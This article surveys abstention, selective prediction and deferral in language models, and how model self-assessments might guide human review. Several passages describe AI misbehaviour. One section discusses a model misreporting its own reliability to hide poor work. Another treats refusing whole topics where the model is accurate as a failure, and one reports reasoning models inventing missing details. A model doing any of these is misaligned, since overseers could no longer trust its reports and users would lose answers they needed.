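Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets four wrong. When all ten answers are sorted from most to least confident, the wrong ones are the fifth, eighth, ninth and tenth. Keeping the top four answers gives 40% coverage and no errors. Keeping seven gives 70% coverage and a risk of one in seven, or 14%, and keeping all ten gives a risk of 40%. These points lie on the risk-coverage curve. The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better.

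The risk-coverage curve depends on the order of the answers by confidence, so temperature scaling, which preserves that order, does not change it. The curve also depends on accuracy, because the risk at full coverage is the error rate. A model can therefore have a lower curve than another because it answers more questions correctly, even if its confidence separates correct from incorrect answers less well.

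Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, show why models' abstention should be compared at equal coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to decline, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest about.

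### Chow's rule

The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when declining is worth it. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs L, and declining costs A, which is less than L. If an answer has probability p of being right, then

expected cost of answering = (1 − p) × L

cost of declining = A

Answering is at least as good as declining when (1 − p) × L ≤ A, which gives

p ≥ 1 − A / L

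If a wrong drug dose does ten times as much harm as sending the patient to a pharmacist, the confidence threshold for answering is 90%. If an error is only twice as harmful as not answering, the threshold falls to 50%.

A threshold on p is also the best selector at any fixed coverage. If a system answers a question with p = 0.6 and declines one with p = 0.8, swapping them leaves coverage the same and reduces expected errors by 0.2. No swap can help once every answered question has a higher p than every declined one.

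Chow's rule needs the true probability of being right, so it depends on the confidence values themselves as well as their ranking. A model that states 95% confidence in chemistry when it is right 70% of the time will answer chemistry questions that the rule would decline. This can happen even if the model is calibrated across all topics combined.

### One threshold and two topics

Suppose a system receives 100 history questions and 100 chemistry questions and uses the same threshold for both. It answers 80 history questions with 4 errors and 60 chemistry questions with 18 errors. Its overall coverage is 70% (140/200) and its overall risk is 15.7% (22/140), but its risk is 5% in history and 30% in chemistry. The table compares this policy with two others.

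| Policy | History: answered (errors) | Chemistry: answered (errors) | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 80 (4) | 60 (18) | 70% | 15.7% |
| Decline all chemistry | 80 (4) | 0 | 40% | 5% |
| Stricter threshold in chemistry | 80 (4) | 20 (1) | 50% | 5% |

With one threshold, 18 of the 60 chemistry answers are wrong. Declining the whole topic avoids those errors but also loses the 42 right answers. By Chow's reasoning, if each error has loss L and each abstention has loss A, answering all 60 questions has a total loss of 18L and declining them has a total loss of 60A. Declining is therefore better only if L is more than 3.3 times A.

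The stricter threshold keeps 19 of the 42 right answers at the same overall risk as declining chemistry questions. This works only if the model's confidence separates right from wrong answers within chemistry.

Accepting more risk in one topic than in another is not always a mistake. If each of the 60 chemistry answers has a 70% chance of being right, and the penalties for errors and abstentions set the threshold at 70%, Chow's rule permits answering them all. One could still object that the errors affect different people, since a chemist gains nothing from the system's low error rate in history.

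### When the topics change

A threshold that works on one mix of topics can fail on another, even if the model behaves the same way within each topic. If the 200 questions above were 50 on history and 150 on chemistry, the system would answer 130 of them with 29 errors. Its risk would rise from 15.7% to 22.3%.

Confidence scores can also be less informative on new topics. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested a model on a mix of questions, some similar to its training data and some from other sources. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions, so its probabilities were a poor guide to which ones it should decline. With a separate error predictor, whose training data included a few unfamiliar examples, the model could answer more questions at the same accuracy.

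Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) that a stricter confidence threshold could raise average accuracy while widening the accuracy gaps between groups. Accuracy fell in some groups, which happens when a group's errors have higher confidence than its right answers. For example, if six right answers have 60% confidence and four wrong ones have 90%, a threshold of 80% keeps only the errors.

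In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested language models on picking out the names of people, organisations and places in increasingly unfamiliar text. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on about 1,000 sentences from US company filings, then tested it on further filings, financial news and general tweets. The table shows AUROC for three kinds of confidence.

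| Confidence signal | Filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole output | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 |
| Probability of the name only | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.682 |

The signal that worked best on filings worked worst on news and tweets, so a developer who chose a signal by testing on filings would have chosen badly for the other two. Zheng and colleagues suggest this happened because most of the output was fixed formatting, which the model produced with near certainty regardless of the text's source.

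On filings, 34.3% of sentences contained an error, but among the 40% with the highest confidence, fewer than 2% did. On news, abstaining cut the error rate from 58.8% to roughly 15–25% at low coverage. On tweets, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no signal could be used to isolate a usefully large group of error-free sentences. The model often labelled prominent capitalised words as names in all five samples, so agreement between samples reflected a stable bias.

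The result for tweets is partly due to how errors were counted. A sentence counts as wrong if it contains any error, and the tweets had about twice as many names per sentence as the filings. When Zheng and colleagues scored each name separately and kept the 60% with the highest confidence, the share that were right rose from 31% to 41% on news and from 31% to 43% on tweets. Confidence was still somewhat informative on tweets, but the model made too many errors for filtering to make it reliable. They recommend first checking whether a text comes from a supported domain and sending it to a person if it doesn't, but they did not test such a check.

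### A separate guarantee for each group

A developer can also set a separate threshold for each topic, with a statistical guarantee. Salem and colleagues build on a method called conformal risk control, which works in four steps:

1. Grade a sample of the model's answers.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the answers that pass it and the errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, using a formula whose bound is too low at most 5% of the time.
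4. Choose the most permissive threshold whose bound is no higher than the permitted risk, such as 10%.

If n answers pass the threshold and none are wrong, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This falls below 10% only when n is at least 29, so a threshold that passes fewer than 29 graded answers cannot qualify for a 10% guarantee. Errors raise this minimum. In the worked example, 4 errors in 80 history answers give a bound of about 11%, so even history, the better topic, would not qualify.

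Guaranteeing several topics at once requires stricter bounds, because each topic adds another chance for a guarantee to fail. Salem and colleagues divide the permitted 5% chance of failure by the number of groups. With 20 topics, each gets 0.25%, and the minimum number of error-free answers per topic rises from 29 to 57. When a group can't support its own threshold, the system uses a broader group's threshold.

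Their main test used 1,172 school science questions, grouped by difficulty because the data had no topic labels. They set thresholds on an equal mix of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested them on a mix in which half were hard. Over 500 random splits, a single threshold for Qwen3-4B exceeded the permitted 10% risk in 47% of them, while separate thresholds for each difficulty group never did. The groups were based on the model's own confidence, which exaggerates the problem. When another model's confidence defined difficulty, the single threshold exceeded the limit in 31% of splits and the separate thresholds in 2%.

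Even without distribution shift, a single threshold exceeded the permitted risk in 9–11% of splits, more than the 5% the guarantee allows. Some of these failures may be false alarms, since a test half of 586 questions can contain more than 10% errors by chance when the true error rate is lower.

Protecting every group at once reduced coverage from 85% to 48% for Qwen3-4B and from 70% to 48% for Llama 3.1 8B. Their risk fell to about 2% when 10% was allowed, so the method made the models abstain far more than necessary. On the harder MMLU-Pro questions, the models answered almost nothing at a permitted risk of 10%.

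Like multicalibration, the method requires graded answers from every group and a way to identify which group a new question belongs to. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama from MMLU-Pro to the science questions, the old threshold gave 29% coverage. A threshold based only on the new questions gave no coverage with 25 graded answers, 28% with 50 and 70% with 500.

For a threshold's guarantee to hold, later questions must also resemble the graded ones within each group. Asking Qwen3-4B to reason step by step raised the risk at its old threshold to 20%. A threshold set on school chemistry questions would carry no guarantee on university ones. A model's forecast for a topic can't replace graded answers, but it could help decide which topics to grade first.

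### Three reasons to decline

Chow's rule treats every abstention alike, but a model may have three different reasons to abstain:

- The question has no definite answer, or lacks the information needed to give one.
- The question has an answer that the model does not know.
- The question belongs to a topic in which the model is too unreliable, whatever its confidence in this answer.

Each reason for abstaining calls for a different next step. The user can supply missing information, a search or another model may find a fact the model doesn't know, and a stronger system or a human expert can take over a whole topic. A user who sees only "I can't answer that" doesn't know which of these would help.

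*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) mainly tested the first reason. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. The benchmark's 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions, covering unknown answers, false premises, matters of opinion, missing context, unclear intentions and facts that may have changed since training. A model counts as abstaining if it expresses doubt, asks for clarification or points out what is wrong with the question.

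The 20 models scored almost perfectly on some datasets and close to zero on others, such as medical cases with missing details. Increasing Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained for reasoning with their original versions and found that the training reduced abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning-trained models sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning, then made up the missing detail and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't.

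These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The main metric was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, so a model that always abstains would score perfectly. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models seldom abstained on answerable questions, so this flaw did not seriously affect their results.

More recent tests suggest that the reasons for abstaining do differ. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, gave 14 models 3,000 questions in August 2026, with reasoning off. A quarter concerned invented people, places or works, a quarter events after the model's training, and a quarter very obscure facts. The last quarter asked for a value that the researchers had blacked out of a document. Across models, scores on the first three kinds correlated strongly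 with one another (0.82 to 0.95) but weakly with scores on the blacked-out documents. Amazon's Nova Pro, for example, ranked first on the documents and tenth on the invented entities. With 14 models, the weak correlations are imprecise, but noticing that a document lacks a value may well be a different skill from noticing a gap in one's own knowledge.

### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, concerns the second reason and reports results by topic. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six domains. The prompt tells models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining earns none. The score is the average scaled to run from −100 to 100. A second measure, the hallucination rate, is the share of wrong answers among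 the questions a model did not get right.

At launch in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, just 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero. Different models led in different domains:

| Domain | Highest score at launch |
|---|---|
| Law | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Software engineering | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Humanities and social sciences | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Business | GPT-5.1 |
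| Health | Grok 4 |
| Science, engineering and mathematics | Grok 4 |

Scores have risen a lot since then. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version that drops questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon leads on this version with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its successor, Fable 5.2, now leads on accuracy, with GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

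The leaderboard's domain chart colours each model's score relative to the best and worst models in that domain. This helps someone choose a model for legal work, for example. But a model can be green in law just because every other model is worse, so the colours don't show which domains it is reliable in.

The overall score also depends on both how much a model knows and how willing it is to decline. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%. If c is its share of right answers and i its share of wrong ones, then c − i = 0.54 and i / (1 − c) = 0.11, so it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 gets 68% right and 22% wrong. Ignoring partly right answers, Gemini has a coverage of about 63% and a risk of 7%, compared with 90% and 24% for Fable.

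Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer subtracts k points instead of one, Gemini scores 0.59 − 0.05k points per question and Fable scores 0.68 − 0.22k, so Fable is better when k is below about 0.5. These figures don't show which model is better at recognising its errors, because Fable might have a risk as low as Gemini's if it answered only the 63% of questions it was most sure about.

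### Whether scoring rules reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this teaches models to guess. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer scores nothing, so a developer who trains or selects models for such scores will favour the ones that guess. On this account, training on text itself produces some errors, and the scoring rules help explain why later training does not remove them.

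"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests subtract points for errors and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses k points, and abstaining scores 0. A model whose answer has probability p of being correct then gains from answering, on average, when p − (1 − p) × k > 0, or p > k / (1 + k). With a penalty of 9 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. AA-Omniscience has a penalty of 1 point, so its threshold is 50%.

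The arithmetic is sound, but how much of models' behaviour it explains is less clear. AbstentionBench provides some support. It found that abstention in one open model, Tülu 3, was reduced by the final training stage, which rewarded only verifiably correct answers.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* reports that the best score on the original version of the benchmark rose from 4.8 at launch to 44 in September 2026. In Anthropic's models, the gain seems to come from greater knowledge. The published scores imply that Claude Opus 4.1 gave wrong answers to about 49% of the questions it didn't get right, while Fable 5.1 did so on about 73%. The comparison is inexact because the questions Fable 5.1 didn't get right are harder, but it gives no sign that Fable has become better at declining. Gemini 4 Carbon's low hallucination rate shows that a strong model can decline much more often.

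Scoring has also begun to change. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka reports that accuracy on AA-Omniscience accounts for 10% of Artificial Analysis's overall index of model intelligence and avoiding hallucinations for another 5%. For a model that knows half the answers and rarely guesses wrong, answering raises the expected score under these weights only when the model is more than about 50% confident.

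A penalty for errors can also be too strong. Excluding a separate calibration component, the combined score of Şenol and colleagues gives 0.75 points for an abstention, 0.45 for a correct unqualified answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that knows an obscure fact therefore scores higher by declining to state it. Models answered 24% of the obscure questions correctly, so it is unreasonable to score those questions as if models couldn't know any of the answers.

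### Training a model to abstain or filtering its answers

Developers can train a model to abstain, or they can let it answer every question and filter out low-confidence answers. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on three factual question sets, using three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each abstention training method, they set the filter's confidence threshold so that the trained model and the filtered model answered the same share of questions.

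They then split risk into two abilities. Let r₀ be the model's original error rate and c the coverage:

risk = r₀ / c − G_ans − ((1 − c) / c) × G_dis

G_ans, the answering ability, is the net number of errors that training corrects, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis, the distinguishing ability, is the share of declined questions that the model would originally have got wrong.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a filter withholds 30 answers, 24 of which are wrong. Then r₀ is 0.4, c is 0.7 and G_dis is 0.8. Sixteen errors remain among the 70 answers given, so the risk is 22.9%. If training also corrects five of those errors, the risk falls to 15.7%, even though the filter is no better at selecting which answers to withhold.

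TruthRL, the strongest of the three training methods, gained most of its advantage from better answers. It gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. On average, 84.3% of the questions it declined were ones the original model got wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a filter based on agreement in meaning among several samples and 59.5% for one based on raw token probabilities.

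Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the models only to answer correctly, then added a filter based on a probe of the models' internal activity. The table shows average risk in per cent, with equal coverage within each row.

| Abstention training method | Trained to abstain | Original model with filter | Accuracy training, then filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL | 26.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
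| UCPO | 32.0 | 26.1 | 22.6 |

The advantage over TruthRL is small and depends on one model. Across TruthRL's three reward settings, accuracy training with a filter had 5 points lower risk than TruthRL on Qwen3-8B, but slightly higher risk on average on the other two models. The results also come from small models and short factual questions, and are not broken down by topic.

A filter's clearest advantage is control, since a developer can move its threshold at any time and use a different one for each topic. Abstention rewards gave less control when Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for abstaining. By Chow's reasoning, a model should then answer when its chance of being right is above 25%, 50% and 75% respectively, so coverage should change a lot, but it changed by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. This is a problem for the proposal to fix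 guessing by changing the scores, since these models did not adjust to the rewards as a rational test-taker would.

The filter works only on a completed answer, so it is unsuitable for long or risky tasks. Solve-or-delegate training or a forecast for the whole topic is more useful for those tasks.

### Refusing a whole topic

Topic-level humility requires a model to judge correctly where it is unreliable, so declining every medical question isn't necessarily humble. Suppose that, given the harm done by wrong answers and by refusals, a model should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. Refusing all medical questions when it would get 95% of them right is then as much a misjudgment as answering everything in a topic where it gets 55% right. Users notice the refusals less because they never see the answers they would have received.

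Scores can hide this failure too. At the launch of AA-Omniscience, a model that refused every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth of 36. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. With a billion parameters, it knows few of the answers, so it must have declined most of the questions. It is rarely wrong, but it would be of little use for any of the 42 topics.

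Refusing a topic can still be the right policy. Chow's rule requires it when no question in the topic reaches the threshold, or when the model's average accuracy is below the threshold and its confidence can't identify better answers. Where an error could kill someone, the threshold may be so high that even 95% accuracy is not enough. (Some refusals, such as declining to explain how to make a weapon, have nothing to do with reliability.)

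Refusing every question on a topic also keeps a developer from finding out when a new version of the model has improved in that topic. If a system never answers chemistry questions, there are no chemistry answers to grade. The developer can avoid this by having the model answer some chemistry questions privately and grading the results.

Errors also matter more to some users than to others, so no single threshold for abstaining suits everyone. A student checking homework may want an answer that is right 70% of the time, while a chemist preparing a reaction may not. A model can let each user decide whether to rely on its answer by adding "I get about 70% of questions like this right", provided the figure is correct for that topic.

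## Deciding what human overseers should check

Declining is only one way to handle a weak topic. A model can also do all the work while people check part of it before anyone relies on it. Suppose it produces 1,000 outputs and its overseers have time for 400 checks. The case for letting the model's topic-level self-assessment guide those checks has five premises:

1. People can't check everything.
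2. The model's errors cluster in some topics.
3. The model can rank its topics by reliability.
4. Its ranking adds to what overseers know from test records.
5. Nothing distorts its report, such as an incentive to look good.

If all five premises are true, overseers will catch more errors by starting with the topics in which the model reports being weakest. There is little doubt that checking is scarce. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) describe online content moderation as a choice, made billions of times a day, between trusting a model and calling in a human reviewer. The other premises need more evidence.

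### A budget of 400 checks

Suppose the 1,000 outputs fall into five topics of 200 each, and a check catches every error it meets.

| Topic | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2% | 4 |
| Summarising | 4% | 8 |
| Chart reading | 6% | 12 |
| Tax questions | 20% | 40 |
| Contract law | 28% | 56 |

Checking 400 outputs at random catches 48 of the 120 errors, or 40%. Checking every output in tax and contract law catches 96. Checking every output in translation and summarising catches only 12, so overseers who follow a reversed ranking of the topics catch far fewer errors than those who ignore the topics.

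A level error would not change which topics reviewers should check first, because it leaves the order of the topics the same, but it would mislead someone deciding how many reviewers to hire. The harm done by each error also matters. If a translation error did more than 14 times as much harm as an error in contract law, reviewers should start with translation.

The gain also depends on how strongly errors cluster by topic. If every topic had an error rate of 12%, checking 400 outputs would catch about 48 errors, whichever topics they came from. Error rates differ between real topics, though often by less than in the example above. *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), a test of industrial knowledge, found that 18 models had the same strongest and weakest domains, and that the difference remained even in models with high overall scores. The gap between metallurgy and the average of the other domains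 was 9.1 points but fell to 5.4 after reweighting, so part of it probably came from the mix of questions.

Current self-reports would do little better than random checking. If the handover scores from Kim and Moon, where 0 is a random order and 1 a perfect one, carried over to this example, the 400 checks would catch roughly these numbers of errors:

| Source of the ranking | Score | Errors caught |
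|---|---|---|
| Models' own estimates | 0.02 | 49 |
| Models' own estimates after training | 0.59 | 76 |
| Other models' accuracy | 0.84 | 88 |

The conversion is rough because Kim and Moon averaged over every possible number of handovers and their tasks had different error rates. It still shows that reviewers would gain little from estimates that pick the harder of two tasks only 52% of the time.

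Some results are more favourable. *Have (A)I Seen this Before?* (2026) asked models to rank documents by how familiar they were with the content. The rankings correlated at 0.74 to 1.0 with expert ratings when the models compared each document with others whose expert scores were known. But this method needs experts to score the reference documents, and familiarity with a document is not the same as accuracy on questions about it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that models' average ratings of confidence and effort on a task correlated with their accuracy on it. The models gave most of these ratings after answering, so the ratings could help reviewers sort finished work but not decide which work to assign.

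### What a self-report adds to test records

Overseers usually start with some information. Jackson and colleagues, for example, publish results on 42 topics for many models. Results for other models also help, since models tend to be weak on the same topics. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found that the ability profiles of different AI systems were similar in shape and differed mainly in level. Language was among the strongest abilities and action planning among the weakest.

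A model's self-report would be most valuable where the model differs from others, because the other models' records are misleading there. Kim and Moon looked at pairs of tasks where the task that was harder for one model was easier for the average model. By definition, other models' accuracy predicts the wrong order for every such pair. After training on their own accuracy, three models chose correctly in 39% to 63% of these pairs, which is about chance. Overseers also couldn't know in advance which pairs these were.

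Overseers can find a model's unusual weaknesses by checking some of its work. In the example, they could use the first 100 checks on 20 outputs from each topic. These would catch 12 errors on average, and tax and contract law would usually stand out. Splitting the other 300 checks equally between those two topics would catch another 72, for a total of 84. A perfect self-report from the start would raise this only to 96.

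*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) supports this use of small samples. For every model tested, marking more sample answers gave a better estimate of its accuracy on the remaining questions, but improving the calibration of its answers did not always improve the ranking of its abilities.

Giving a model's past results to the model instead of to its overseers may even lose information. Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own past results and asked them to predict their behaviour in new conditions. Across the tests that allowed this, the correlation between predictions and behaviour was 0.19. It was 0.28 when a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, made predictions from the same results. The models were also no better at using their own record than at using another model's.

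A model's self-report is therefore most useful for new or private topics that have no results yet and that nobody has started checking. Even then, the model's token probabilities on a few ungraded answers may reveal more about its particular weaknesses than its stated forecast does.

### Choosing outputs within a topic

Once reviewers have chosen a topic, the model's confidence in each answer can help them decide which outputs to read. Suppose the less confident half of the outputs in every topic contains 80% of the errors. That corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 to 0.71, which many current models reach. The table shows the average number of errors caught.

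| How reviewers choose | 200 checks | 400 checks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 24 | 48 |
| At random from the less confident half of every topic | 38 | 77 |
| Worst topics first | 56 | 96 |
| By topic and confidence together | 77 | 98 |

With 400 checks, reviewers can read everything in the two worst topics, so confidence adds almost nothing to a good ranking of topics. With 200 checks, they catch more errors by reading the less confident half of both topics than by reading everything in contract law (77 instead of 56). Confidence is also a good substitute for a topic ranking when nobody knows which topics are weak. If it were calibrated within each topic, reviewers could sort all 1,000 outputs by confidence without a separate ranking of topics.

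A model's confidence is more informative in some topics than in others. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) measured how much four models' confidence revealed about whether their trivia answers were right. It revealed least in science and technology for all four models, and most in popular culture for three. For Gemma 2, the best topic scored more than three times as high as the worst. Reviewers should therefore test whether low confidence predicts errors in a topic before relying on it there.

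### Learning to defer

The example assumes that people always recognise an error, but experts make mistakes too. Learning to defer accounts for this. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes it as an extension of abstention in which the system passes the questions it declines to an expert, and learns when to do so at the same time as it learns to make predictions.

Let p be the model's chance of being right and q the expert's. If a wrong final answer costs L and the expert's time costs R, then

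expected cost of keeping the question = (1 − p) × L

expected cost of deferring = (1 − q) × L + R

Deferring is cheaper when q − p > R / L.

The model's weakest topic is therefore not always the best one to hand to an expert. Suppose the expert's time costs a tenth as much as an error. If the model is right 60% of the time in one topic and the expert 65%, the five-point gain doesn't justify the expense. If the model is right 80% of the time in another topic and the expert 98%, the 18-point gain does. Deferring also becomes less worthwhile when many questions wait for a few people. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this situation, using the term "congested experts".

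Bachar and colleagues built a system of this kind for content moderation. They trained a small classifier to predict whether a language model's decision about a post was right, using the model's token probabilities, its stated confidence and whether it called the case inconclusive. Combining these signals gave a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than any single one, for models from the Gemini, GPT, Llama and Qwen families. A model could call a case inconclusive for two reasons. If evidence was missing, such as the words spoken in a video, the case went to a senior reviewer. If the policy didn't cover the case, that was treated as a sign that the policy should change.

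However, their cost formula counts the benefit of catching an error twice, because it adds the cost of each missed error and also subtracts that cost for each error caught. They set the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of a missed error. With a reviewer who is always right, the inequality above justifies escalation only when the model's chance of being right is below 36%. The double counting raises that threshold to 68%, so some reviews would cost more than they save.

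A model can also get help partway through a task. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, a model uses its token probabilities to estimate whether it will fail as it writes, and hands over to a stronger model when failure looks likely. This avoids finishing attempts that would fail, but the benefit depends on how well calibrated the estimate is. Stated confidence may be a poor basis for deciding when to hand over, since Barkan and colleagues found that most models' estimates did not improve as they worked on software problems.

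### Escalating from a cheap judge to a stronger one

Developers often use a language model as a judge, for example to choose the better of two responses. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) arranges several judge models from cheapest to most expensive. If the first judge's confidence is high enough, the system accepts its verdict. Otherwise, the system passes the case to the next judge. If the last judge's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict, and the case can go to a person.

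To measure confidence, the researchers showed a language model judge examples of preferences from five human annotators, one annotator at a time, and averaged the probabilities it gave to each verdict. When GPT-4 Turbo judged general chat responses, the averaged probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for its ordinary token probabilities and 0.55 for its stated confidence.

The researchers then set each threshold using 500 pairs with known human preferences and the same kind of upper bound as Salem and colleagues. They started with the strictest threshold and lowered it until the bound exceeded the permitted rate, then used the last threshold that passed. Each bound is too low at most 10% of the time. The search can end at an unsafe threshold only if the strictest unsafe one passes, so the whole search also has at most a 10% chance of choosing an unsafe threshold.

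When the target was 90% agreement with people on summaries, the system met it in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data and gave a verdict on 55.7% of pairs. Using GPT-4 Turbo alone, and accepting verdicts in which it had at least 90% confidence, met the target in only 42% of splits. The two cheaper judges, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, supplied more than half the system's verdicts. These models are old, but the guarantee doesn't depend on which models the system uses.

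*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) offers a weaker guarantee that is easier to meet. If the permitted error rate is α, each accepted verdict in the graded data subtracts α from a total if it is right and adds 1 − α if it is wrong. A threshold qualifies if the total is −1 or lower. At a limit of 10%, ten right verdicts with no errors are enough, as are 19 right verdicts with one error. Jung and colleagues' method would need at least 22 right verdicts with no errors.

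SCOPE, the method from Badshah and colleagues, guarantees that the error rate stays below the limit only on average over all the sets of graded data a developer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold that is too permissive. Jung and colleagues' method limits how often that happens. In tests at a 10% limit, SCOPE's average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%, which leaves almost no margin for a single deployment.

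Judges often favour a response because of its position, so SCOPE measures uncertainty by showing the judge each pair of responses in both orders and averaging its preferences. The stated confidence of one judge, Qwen2.5-7B, was no better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.50.

Confidence is also harder to use when a judge has many responses to choose from. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) found in simulations with 20 candidates that higher confidence no longer reliably meant more agreement with people about the best response. Confidence still predicted whether the human choice was among the judge's top three. The proposed method therefore makes a shortlist first and then chooses from it. It guarantees agreement of at least (1 − ε)(1 − α), where ε and α are the permitted error rates. If both are 5%, the guarantee is about 90%.

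All these guarantees hold only if later cases resemble the graded ones, and with a single threshold, the error rate in one topic can still be well above the overall limit.

### Which cases deserve an expert's time

An LLM judge can be uncertain because it lacks knowledge or because experts disagree. More expert labels help only in the first case. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates the two with a statistical model that treats the judge's prediction as worth a certain number of expert labels. A predicted even split suggests ignorance if the prediction is worth few labels and disagreement among experts if it is worth many.

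Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people, with GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge. Getting further labels for the 10% of pairs on which the judge was most uncertain for lack of knowledge reduced error by 15.0 units, compared with 8.2 when pairs were chosen by total uncertainty. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels reduced it by 14.3, and the 0.7-unit difference from the first method could be due to chance. A reviewer could therefore start with the topics that have the fewest graded outputs, without using a statistical model.

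The judge's stated confidence was no help in deciding what to check. In a second experiment, it predicted rolls of loaded dice from written descriptions. Its confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information about the die, and 15 when the description made its predictions almost perfect.

### How people read a model's confidence

Warnings help only if reviewers interpret them correctly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, but not the models' token-based confidence. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right.

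With the models' ordinary explanations, people overestimated accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. They also could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. Part of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only about half right. Someone who knew roughly how accurate a chatbot usually is would have been overconfident on these questions. The choice of questions can't explain the low AUROCs, which don't depend on the average level of confidence.

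In a second experiment, the models' explanations varied in length and began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". People trusted the answers less when the wording was less certain. They trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them recognise errors. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. People's estimates for these responses were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately.

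Better estimates did not lead to better decisions, though. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, which matched the model's in 82% of responses. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Most participants were not experts, so they could notice that an answer was doubtful without being able to correct it. A warning is more useful to a reviewer who knows the topic or can pass the question on to someone who does.

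The models in these experiments are now old, and the warnings were about single answers. A forecast for a whole topic might affect people differently, for example by making them read everything on that topic more carefully. In long tasks, the reviewer may also never see the agent's doubts, since Sun and colleagues found that agents were most likely to mention conflicting answers in the first tenth of their work.

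### Reviewers who relax and models that misreport

Reviewers may pay less attention to topics that a model rates as safe, even after they stop being safe. Suppose a new version of the model raises the error rate in summarising from 4% to 30%. Reviewers who read only tax and contract law would miss all 60 summarising errors. The 20 initial checks in every topic protect against this, because reviewers would find about six errors in summarising instead of one or none. Overseers should therefore keep doing these checks after they have a ranking they trust.

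A model may also have an incentive to misreport its ability. Training that rewards impressive answers could lead it to overstate what it can do, and models already tend to describe their own conduct more favourably than that of AI in general. A model could also hide poor work by calling its worst topics safe, which in the example could reduce the number of errors caught from 96 to 12. Even so, a model's claim about a topic is fairly easy to test, because it implies an error rate. If a model reports 2% errors in contract law and the true rate is 28%, a random sample of 20 outputs will contain five or six errors on average.

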